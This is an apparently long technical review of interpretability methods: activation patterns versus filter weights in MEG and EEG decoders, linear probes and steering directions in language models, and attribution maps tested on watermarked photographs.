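Let s and d be independent with variance 1, and let each sensor have a little noise of its own. If the temporal filter passes s and blocks d, x₂ contains only noise after filtering, so the best sensor weights are w = (1, 0). Ignoring the small noise, the covariance of the unfiltered data is [2, 3; 3, 9], and multiplying it by w gives the pattern (2, 3). This places the source mainly at the second sensor, which s never reaches. The covariance of the filtered data is [1, 0; 0, 0], which gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

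Petrosyan and colleagues tested the recipe in simulations where they knew the true sources. Patterns from the filtered covariance matched the true patterns better than raw weights or patterns from the unfiltered covariance did.

The recipe still omits part of the general formula, A = ΣxWΣŝ⁻¹. When there are several recovered signals, the formula also multiplies by the inverse of their covariance, Σŝ⁻¹, which separates sources that rise and fall together. Semenkov and colleagues instead compute each branch's pattern separately. Zubarev and colleagues also left out the inverse covariance, because they doubted that filters trained to extract only the informative part of a signal would give an undistorted estimate of its covariance.

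This could matter for speech, because both auditory cortices follow the same sound. Suppose the left and right sources have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, and a branch recovers the left one perfectly. The pattern is then the left source's field plus 0.8 times the right source's field. A map with activity on both sides therefore does not show that the branch combines both sources.

### Where the patterns point

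Semenkov and colleagues had 675 patterns, one for each of 25 branches in each of 27 participants. Each pattern gives the strength of a signal at the sensors, and many different arrangements of currents in the brain could produce the same readings. To choose one, they used the minimum norm estimate, a standard method that finds the weakest currents that account for the pattern reasonably well. They placed the results on a single template brain because the available scans let them reconstruct the cortex for only six participants.

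They then grouped patterns with similar locations and frequencies. The largest clusters lay along the upper part of both temporal lobes, which processes sound. Others lay further back and higher up, towards areas linked to speech sounds and movement, and a third group lay in the left inferior frontal region. A separate method, which looks for a few point-like sources that would explain the main patterns, also found sources in both auditory cortices, and some in the frontal lobe and the inner part of the temporal lobe.

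This agrees well with what neuroscientists know about speech perception, but it shows only that the result is plausible, since anyone would expect activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories. The formula also contributes to the resemblance, because multiplying by the covariance pulls a pattern towards the strongest activity in the recording. Even random weights would therefore tend to produce smooth maps that look like brain activity. Comparing the maps with those of an untrained network would show how much the training added, but Semenkov and colleagues do not report this comparison.

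They relate the clusters to particular speech areas when presenting the results, but later decline to assign individual clusters to named areas. The shared template makes the clusters' locations uncertain by more than the distance between some neighbouring clusters.

The temporal patterns are harder to interpret. Branches with sources on the left tended to have a slow component and a weaker one at 13.3 Hz, while those on the right had mainly a slow component at around 6.6 Hz. Semenkov and colleagues connect this with a theory that the left auditory cortex analyses speech over shorter periods than the right. But a filter of 15 values at 100 values per second can separate frequencies only in steps of about 6.7 Hz, so 6.6 and 13.3 Hz are only one step apart. Semenkov and colleagues noticed the difference between the two sides by eye and plan to check whether it holds across participants.

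Slow components may dominate partly because of the recordings themselves. At each frequency, a temporal pattern's strength is roughly the filter's gain multiplied by the power of the branch's signal. If that signal has four times as much power at 5 Hz as at 13 Hz, and the filter amplifies 13 Hz twice as much as 5 Hz, the pattern will be twice as strong at 5 Hz as at 13 Hz.

The maps also describe slightly altered versions of the filters the network used to retrieve speech. Before computing any patterns, Semenkov and colleagues subtracted each temporal filter's average so that the filter would not respond to a constant offset. For filters this short, the subtraction mainly changes their response below about 7 Hz, where much of the brain's response to speech lies.

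### Replacing brain activity with matched donors

Semenkov and colleagues examined which features of speech the network responds to by changing the recordings and measuring the effect on retrieval. They tested 19 features, including silence, loudness, several types of speech sound and how predictable a word was from its context.

For vowels, for example, they took each test recording that contains vowels and replaced the MEG activity during every vowel with activity of the same length from elsewhere in the story. The replacement, or donor, came from the same person in the same session. They copied all 208 sensors together and blended the edges over 20 milliseconds. They made two versions of each recording, one with donors recorded during other vowels and one with donors recorded during consonants. The result is the difference in the correct audio's rank between the two versions.

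Both versions replace data because any replacement removes the activity specific to those three seconds and adds joins that do not occur in normal recordings. Comparing consonant donors with the untouched recording would count all of this damage as an effect of vowels. With donors in both versions, most of the general damage cancels. The design also avoids much of the problem that half-erased photographs cause in deletion tests, because every inserted piece is real brain activity.

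Replacement alone did not ruin retrieval; if it had, the comparison would tell us little. With donors that had the feature, the correct segment's average rank was between 23 and 154, depending on the feature, compared with 503 for random ordering. Semenkov and colleagues averaged over five pairs of donors for each segment and corrected their significance tests for the number of features.

| Feature | Places lost when the donor lacked the feature |
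|---|---|
| Silence | 75.6 |
| High loudness | 60.8 |
| Vowels | 38.7 |
| Sudden changes in sound | 36.2 |
| Fricatives, such as "f" | 12.8 |
| Stops, such as "t" | 9.3 |
| Sibilants, such as "s" | 7.9 |
| Words that were surprising in context | 7.3 |
| Seven others, including word onsets and invented words | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| High uncertainty about the next word | 1.4, not significant |
| Beginnings of silences | 0.05, not significant |
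| Rare words | −3.0 |
| Random word lists | −17.8 |

The same fifteen features had a significant positive effect in all six trained networks. This is strong evidence that the network depends on differences in brain activity associated with these features. For example, if a pause in the audio coincides with brain activity recorded during speech, the network is less likely to find the right segment.

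The table doesn't rank the features by importance, because a long silence leads to more replacement than a brief word onset. It also doesn't isolate the features. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, so part of the vowel effect may come from loudness. Some of the significant effects are tiny, and the smallest is less than one place among 1,005 candidates.

None of this tests the source maps, because the replacements change all the sensors at once and do not involve the patterns. The results would be identical if someone had swapped left and right in every map. The large effects of silence and loudness fit the clusters in the auditory cortex, as Semenkov and colleagues note, but the experiment does not show that the information came from there.

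### The reversed result for random word lists

The stories sometimes break off into randomly ordered lists of words from the previous five minutes. When Semenkov and colleagues replaced the brain activity recorded during these lists, donors from ordinary narrative gave a rank 17.8 places better than donors from other word lists. They had expected the opposite, because words that make no sense in context usually produce an extra brain response that the network could have used.

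They conclude that brain activity during random lists carries less recoverable information about the audio than activity during coherent speech. Other researchers have found that the brain follows speech less closely when sentence structure is missing, which supports this. But the substitution result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both kinds of donor were recorded while the person was hearing different words, so neither contains information about the words in the target segment. A donor rich in information about its own words could make retrieval worse by making the decoder's output more like the wrong audio.

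Comparing accuracy on untouched word lists with accuracy on untouched narrative would be more direct. The result is described as an improvement, but it is relative to word-list donors, not to the original recording. The effect was negative in all six networks, ranging from −15.9 to −18.4, so it was not an accident of one training run, but all six used the same participants and donors.

### What removing a branch would show

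Semenkov and colleagues did not remove branches from a trained network. They varied the number of branches, but trained a new network each time. Accuracy levelled off between 10 and 25 branches. In one set of runs, a network with 15 branches put the correct segment first 39.5% of the time, against 40.0% with 25. So 15 branches can be enough for a network trained with only 15, but a network trained with 25 may still depend on all 25.

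Removing the branches behind the source maps would test whether the network depends on them. A branch could have a clear pattern in the auditory cortex but almost no effect on retrieval, because later layers ignore it or another branch carries the same signal. A branch can also be a suppressor for later layers. Its pattern would then correctly locate a disturbance unrelated to speech, yet removing the branch would hurt retrieval.

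The result would depend on how the branch was removed. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested several large networks trained on EEG recordings by disabling random electrodes. When each electrode had a 50% chance of being disabled, setting the disabled ones to zero lowered one network's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points on average, while leaving them out of the input lowered it by only 2.4 points. Most of the loss from zeroing came from how the network handled zeros, not from missing information.

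The later layers of the speech decoder always need 25 inputs, so one can't simply leave a branch out. It would be better to replace its signal with the same branch's signal from another moment in the session. One could also use the paired donors on one group of branches at a time. If replacing silences only in the branches with auditory patterns harmed decoding nearly as much as replacing them in all branches, that would connect a feature of speech to particular branches for the first time.

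Even then, the location would need its own test, since a branch can be essential while its map puts the source in the wrong place. An earlier speech decoder that used electrodes inside the skull provides some evidence about location. According to Semenkov and colleagues, the same method pointed to sites that corresponded with regions where electrical stimulation had stopped or disrupted speech. That is better evidence than agreement with a textbook, because the stimulation tested what those regions do.

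### Relevance propagation on EEG transformers

Researchers can also trace the network's output back to the electrodes without changing its design, using layer-wise relevance propagation. Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026), in *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, did this with LaBraM, a transformer that its developers had pretrained on about 2,500 hours of EEG. The version of relevance propagation they used has special rules for the transformer's attention weights, which change with the input.

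They started with a task whose answer they knew, detecting heartbeats from the EEG. The heart's electrical activity is strongest in the electrodes closest to it, and almost all the relevance fell on Iz, the electrode nearest the heart in their setup. This is a useful check but an easier one than the two-channel example, because here the heartbeat was the target rather than the noise.

The maps were more informative for a task in which people moved, or imagined moving, their left or right fist. Of five networks that started from the pretrained model, two were right more than 70% of the time on new people and three did little better than chance. Those three had high relevance at electrodes near the eyes. The experiment showed a target on the left or right of a screen, so the three networks had probably learned to detect eye movements in a way that did not work on new people. The maps alone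 could not confirm this, because the electrodes near the eyes might also have been suppressors.

Even the successful networks had relevance at the sides of the head, closer to areas associated with the eyes and face than to those for the hands. To test whether signals there were useful, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained 20 new networks under each of three conditions. Average accuracy was 66.4% with all electrodes, 63.5% with only ten at the sides, and 58.4% without those ten. The ten electrodes clearly carry useful information, but as with the speech decoder's branches, training new networks does not show what the original ones depended on.

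They tested this directly in their most successful network by replacing up to ten electrodes with the average of all electrodes, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how far the output moved towards the opposite decision. The average movement was 0.80 when relevance propagation ranked the electrodes, 0.34 when gradient times input ranked them, and 0.05 when the order was random. This is good evidence that the relevance propagation map identified electrodes the output depended on, although a suppressor would also do well on this test.

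The evidence that the network depends on what the map highlights is therefore better for the relevance maps than for the speech decoder's source maps. But the relevance maps are less informative about where in the brain the signal arises, because each electrode picks up many sources and each source reaches many electrodes. Širca and colleagues, who also made relevance maps for EEG networks, consider agreement with expected brain areas necessary but not sufficient for trusting a decoder.

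*EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) maps the relevance scores from electrodes to sources, using a physical model of how currents in the brain reach the scalp. For gradient times input, a source's score is its estimated activity multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activity. In the heartbeat example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, the output is x₁ − x₂ = s. Channel x₂ gets a score of −d, but source d gets zero because changing d shifts both channels equally and leaves the output the same. A correct model of the sources can therefore remove a suppressor's credit without using the data covariance.

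There are usually far more possible sources than electrodes, so estimates of the sources' activity are uncertain. Shama and colleagues achieved a spatial accuracy of 69.2% in simulations with known sources. In recordings from people with epilepsy, their method was correct half the time about the region where the seizure began.

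## A linear probe in a language model: detecting a concept and finding its direction

Researchers can study a language model much as they study a brain, but they can record every unit exactly and change any of them. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. At each layer, the model represents each token in the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on these hidden states to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

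The probe's weights are an extraction filter applied to hidden units instead of sensors. The weight vector has as many entries as the hidden state, so it also defines a direction in which researchers could push that state, which is called *steering*. For example, they might add a "truth" direction to the hidden state of a false statement to see whether the model then labels the statement as true. But the weights that best detect a concept may not point in the direction the hidden state moves when the concept is present.

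### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two units. True statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so truth moves the state along the first axis. A second feature, say the formality of the wording, is unrelated to truth and moves the state along (1, 1) by a random amount with a variance of 1. Each unit also has its own noise, with a variance of 0.25. The covariance within each class is then

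Σ = [1.25, 1; 1, 1.25],

and the difference between the class means is (2, 0).

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a situation like this one. They prove that for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ · (2, 0) ∝ (1, −0.8).

The activation pattern is the covariance of all the data multiplied by w. The difference between the classes adds 1 to the first entry of Σ, so the pattern is (2.25 − 0.8, 1 − 1) = (1.45, 0), which points along the first axis.

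| Direction | Value, up to scale | Accuracy as a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | (1, −0.8) | 93% |
| Difference between class means | (1, 0) | 81% |
| Activation pattern | (1, 0) | 81% |

The weights detect truth best because subtracting 0.8 of the second unit cancels most of the effect of formality. But they point 39 degrees away from the direction in which truth moves the hidden state. Since (1, −0.8) equals 1.8 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 1), pushing a statement's hidden state along the weights moves it toward truth and also away from formality.

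The pattern agrees with the difference in means because, when a label has two values, the covariance of each unit with the label, divided by the label's variance, is exactly the difference in means, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space*. As with brain decoders, the weights coincide with the pattern for every possible concept only when the state varies equally in every direction, a condition that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also gives. A weaker condition is enough for a single concept. For example, if formality moved the state along (0, 1), it would not interfere with the first unit, and the weights, the pattern and the difference in means would all point along (1, 0).

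As in the heartbeat example, a penalty on large weights can leave some noise in the probe's output. The pattern then differs from the difference in means, though in practice the gap can be tiny. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the directions for 150 probes in two language models. The median cosine similarity between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99 in both models, while between the weights and the pattern it was 0.30 in one and 0.23 in the other. The weights also varied more when the probes were trained on different subsets of the questions.

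The difference in means has its own weakness because it includes everything that correlates with the label. If true statements were also more formal by 1 on average, the difference would be (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). No formula could separate truth from formality without further assumptions or data in which the two don't go together.

### Concept vectors in image networks

A *concept activation vector* is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a concept people understand, such as a band-aid in a photograph of skin. Researchers usually use the weights of a linear classifier, which are a filter, as this direction. Pahde and colleagues tested what the choice of direction affects in image networks by comparing such filters with the pattern, which here is the difference in means.

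The researchers controlled which images contained the concept so that they could measure its correct direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. They then compared a network's activations for the same image with and without the concept, which gave the correct direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the correct direction, while the filter was better at detecting the concept.

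The first result is almost guaranteed, because the correct direction is a difference between activations with and without the concept. Applying the vectors is more informative. One application, TCAV, measures how the output changes as the activations move along the vector. Its score is the share of images containing the concept for which the output would rise, so 0.5 means no consistent influence.

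In the two-unit example, if the later layers depend only on the second unit, truth has no effect on the output. The slope along the pattern is correctly zero, but along the weights (1, −0.8) it is −0.8, as if truth strongly lowered the output. In the bird experiment, each class depended on one part, so the scores should have been far from 0.5. They were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks with patterns, but in only one with filters.

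The other application tries to stop a network from relying on a concept by penalising its gradient along the vector. Pahde and colleagues tested the corrected networks on images that all had the timestamp. The pattern raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 54% to 73%, while the best filter raised it to 60%. With the pattern, however, accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%. On the X-rays, the best filter beat the pattern in this network, 74% to 67%. With real band-aids, the choice between pattern and filter made no difference to the network's accuracy on the altered images. The pattern was often, but not always, better for correcting a network. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters when the aim is to detect a concept.

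### Early results on truth

Marks and Tegmark asked in 2023 whether language models have a direction for truth. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. To find where a model might represent truth, they copied hidden states from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement. The states at the end of the statement were among those that changed the model's answer, so Marks and Tegmark trained probes on them. In the larger models, the difference in means was about as accurate as logistic regression on kinds of statement absent from the training data.

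Marks and Tegmark then tested steering with prompts that contained two statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a statement about a Spanish word for the model to mark. When this last statement was false, they added each probe's direction to the hidden states. In the table, 0 means the answer did not change, and 1 means the model marked false statements as true with the same confidence as true ones.

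| Text used to find the direction | 13B model, logistic regression | 13B model, difference in means | 70B model, logistic regression | 70B model, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

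The difference in means did better than logistic regression in every row, and by a wide margin in the 13-billion-weight model. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted the directions from true statements in the 70-billion-weight model, both methods came close to 1 for the four sets of factual statements, and logistic regression did better for two of them.

Some of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that it moved the probe's own score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones. The shortest push that does this is along the weights. In the two-unit example, that push is (1.22, −0.98), with a length of 1.56, while the difference in means has a length of 2. The ratio of these lengths is the cosine between the two directions, so with a cosine of 0.30 the push along the weights would be less than a third as long as the difference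 in means.

The direction in the last row of the table came from text that made no factual claims and differed only in whether its last token was probable. It detected truth worse than chance on some datasets, but it steered the answers well. In the Spanish test, true statements also tended to be probable (the correlation was 0.95), so pushing the model towards "probable" could have the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Negated statements help to separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, the most probable country is France, which makes the statement false.

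### Detection and steering on the same concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma models and 144 training examples per concept. For detection, they measured how often a passage containing the concept scored higher than one without it. For steering, they shifted the hidden states while the model answered ordinary requests. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that contains the concept but makes no sense gets 0.

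| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well. Steering strength is unlikely to explain this gap, since Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best using half of the requests and reported results on the other half. Asking the model for the concept worked far better than either method.

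Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between. They used the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference in means and I is the identity matrix. In the two-unit example, λ = 0 gives the weights (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives about (1, −0.44), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). They compared the directions at the same side effect, measured by how much the push changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

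In three recent models, the best detectors of truth and sentiment scored between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best steering directions were always closer to the difference in means. For truth, the best detector changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. Across ten layers per model, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This is much better evidence than the earlier comparisons, because no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

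The best direction for steering is less clear. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27% to 56%. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models. They also measured shifts in the models' preferences, which can shift without changing their final answers.

Other results agree that a method can detect a concept well but steer poorly, or the reverse. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the covariance-corrected difference in means separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 for steering and caused refusals and repetition. An average of the directions from several separate probes scored 0.530 for steering, so directions from probes can sometimes steer well. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained add-on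 called a shift adapter came within 6% of a standard fine-tuning method at steering on AxBench's concepts, although its detection score was only 0.571.

Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many directions without using labels, ranked low in AxBench, but that ranking may not be final either. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, based on tests on Stack Exchange forums, that they can outperform simple baselines.

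### Decoded, carried and used

A successful probe may lead people to make three different claims about a concept, each of which needs its own experiment.

The weakest claim is that one can *decode* the concept from the hidden states. Accuracy on new examples supports this claim, but it is weak evidence about the model if the concept is obvious from the text. In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words, without using the Gemma models, scored 0.914 for detection.

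A stronger claim is that a direction *carries* the concept, meaning that the hidden state moves in that direction when the concept changes. The best evidence comes from pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, like the images with and without a timestamp. Another test is to remove the direction and train a new probe on what is left. In the two-unit example, removing the difference in means leaves only the second unit, which is the same for true and false statements, so a new probe can only guess. Removing the direction of the old probe's weights, (1, −0.8), disables that probe, but a new one still reaches 66% accuracy.

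The third claim is that the model's later layers *use* the information the direction carries. Testing this requires changing the hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) steered a model along a learned direction for correctness, and accuracy changed by 9.1 percentage points between the two extremes. Steering along a random direction, or one perpendicular to the learned direction, changed accuracy by less than 1 point, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

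There is reason to expect a model to use a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements may tend to appear alongside other true statements, so distinguishing them from false ones would help to predict what comes next. A small network they trained on such data learned to make this distinction.

A model may use a concept even when steering fails to change its behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on medical triage in which a probe detected hazards with a score of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on them. The interventions may have used the wrong direction, or the model may have represented the hazards in several places. Removing a direction can be inconclusive for the same reason. In *Steering the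 Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction changed the language in which a model wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity.

### Steering along a direction that the network does not use

*Representation Without Control* (2026) calls decoding combined with steering a stronger test than either alone. It is, but a direction can pass both without being the one that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network small enough to work out by hand. It turns its input x into three hidden units and combines them into an output:

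h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit contains the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third passes the input to the output.

If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the value along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the value from a run on x = 5, we add (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network normally gives for x = 5, although the signal normally reaches the output through the third unit. The direction combines the first unit, which carries the input, with the second, which can change the output, and neither unit does both.

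Copying the first two units completely exposes the problem. The hidden state is then (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Their sentences mention two people, say Mary and John, and break off just as John is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction inside one block of the network so that copying it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would favour "John". Copying it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but copying the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction learned in the hidden state after the block kept most of its effect in the same test.

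Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in the three-unit network depends on the choice of axes, and other researchers dispute that the team's examples in real models involve unused pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) doesn't require settling this. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of copying all of it. In the three-unit network, copying from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, copying along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, and copying the third unit raises it by 4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of changing the input from 1 to 5.

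A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state if the rest of the state pushes the other way. In one test on film reviews, a direction trained to change the answer moved it three times as far as replacing the entire review. In these experiments, training the direction to match the network's own effect, instead of rewarding a larger one, removed most of the excess.

Probe weights and differences in means avoid this bias, because neither is chosen for its effect on the output. But the person steering still chooses the strength of the push, and a strong push can produce hidden states that no ordinary text would, in which case the output shows how the later layers respond to an artificial state. Marks and Tegmark limited this risk by scaling their pushes to the gap between true and false statements, and by comparing the result with the model's answers to true statements.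 Even so, a score of 1 on their scale would not prove that the model normally uses the direction, since copying along (1, 1, 0) in the three-unit network would also score exactly 1.

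## Watermarked photographs: whether maps depend on what the model learned

The best-known success of an attribution map concerns a horse classifier. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that feeds statistics of small image patches to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

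The two models' relevance maps, made with LRP, looked very different. On one horse picture, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked a photographer's copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

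They compared the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the posture of the person asking. They concluded that a model can score well on a test while using a bad strategy, and that maps can expose this. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Samek and Müller wrote that in extreme cases a single test image is enough to expose it. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), the map for a deep network trained on the same collection showed high relevance on the watermark, which the researchers took as confirmation that the network relied on it.

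*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also exaggerates the story, describing a classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because of the tag. Only a fifth of the pictures had the tag, so it could not have produced that accuracy. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically grouped the classifier's maps, they found that the classifier also responded to horses with riders and to the hurdles at horse shows.

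The edited pictures are good evidence that the classifier depended on the tag. The map only indicated what to edit, and a method that marks every watermark, whether or not the model uses it, would have led to the same edit.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether maps mark a watermark because a network has learned to rely on it. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the *balanced* version, half of each had it, so it did not help distinguish cats from dogs. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

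| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The scores are AUROCs, here the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The scores of networks trained on the confounded collection fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped tell dogs from cats, so these networks had learned the shortcut.

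The researchers then made maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used five attribution methods: integrated gradients, two variants of LRP called ε and αβ, Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and deconvolution, which resembles the gradient but passes only positive values back through each rectifier. They took the absolute value of every score and computed the relative importance of the watermarked area:

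RIW = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels).

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%. A ratio of 1 means that it gets its proportional share of the importance, and a ratio of 2 means that it gets 24% of the total. These are the averages for dog pictures with the watermark:

| Method | Trained on confounded | Trained on balanced | Trained without watermarks |
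|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Pixel brightness (no network) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

On the same pictures without the watermark, every ratio lies between 0.97 and 1.24. Cat pictures gave similar results.

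All five methods assigned more importance to the watermark in networks trained without watermarked images than in the other networks. Someone who took a high ratio as a sign of shortcut learning would therefore suspect the wrong networks.

Clark and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in RIW that each factor explains. Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Among the networks trained with watermarks, the choice between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% or 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share explained by training to between 8% and 31%, mostly because of the high ratios in the last column.

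R² also makes the effect of training look smaller than it is, because it squares differences. For integrated gradients, adding the watermark raised the ratio by 0.69 on average in the confounded and balanced networks, while confounded training raised it by 0.12 compared with balanced training. The second difference is about a sixth of the first, so its R² is about a thirty-sixth as large. All five methods did give the watermark more credit when it had been a clue during training, but someone with one network and one map can't see that difference, because they have nothing to compare the map with.

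### Lightness as the clue

A second experiment in *Feature salience* altered each whole photograph instead of one area of it. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version learned this shortcut even more thoroughly, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

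Darkness and brightness are equally useful to a network that has learned this shortcut, since one indicates an animal and the other a vehicle. A map that reflected the shortcut should therefore give the lightness channel extra credit in both dark and bright pictures. Four of the five methods gave it more credit in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained. Only deconvolution gave lightness slightly more credit in both after confounded training, and it showed no noticeable difference after the other two kinds of training.

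A likely reason is that integrated gradients and LRP-ε multiply by the input, at least approximately, while deconvolution does not. The average lightness was about one third in the darkened pictures and two thirds in the brightened ones, so multiplying the same slope by the input would give about twice the attribution in a brightened picture.

### Whether the credit could be faithful

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning brightness, contrast and other visible properties of the test picture, and are largely independent of the network. The results firmly support the part of this conclusion that credit on a watermark is not good evidence that a network learned a shortcut. Independence from the network is harder to establish, because a network can respond to something it never learned to use.

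The networks trained without watermarks appear to do this. Their AUROC was 0.898 on plain pictures, 0.871 on balanced ones and 0.847 on confounded ones. The balanced and confounded test sets both have the watermark on half of their pictures and differ only in which animals have it. The further fall on the confounded set, where most of the watermarked pictures show dogs, suggests that the watermark pushed scores towards "cat" on average, though the size of the effect varied between networks. If the watermark moved the output, a faithful map should give it some credit, even though it was never a clue in training. That credit is an error under the statistical association property, but it may correctly describe what the output depends on.

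The balanced networks are a better test. Their AUROC stayed between 0.886 and 0.892, so the watermark seems to have had little overall effect on their output. The ratio for integrated gradients still rose from 1.04 to 1.64 when the watermark appeared on dog pictures. This is the strongest evidence for the salience explanation, but taking absolute values could produce the same result. Suppose part of a network's score is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, for two neighbouring pixels that the watermark brightens from 0.4 to 0.8. Gradient times input assigns them credit of 0.2 and −0.2 without the watermark, and 0.4 and −0.4 with it. The signed credit sums to zero both times, which correctly shows that the watermark does not change the score. The absolute credit doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, so a network that cancels a watermark by subtraction would seem to rely on it more when it is present.

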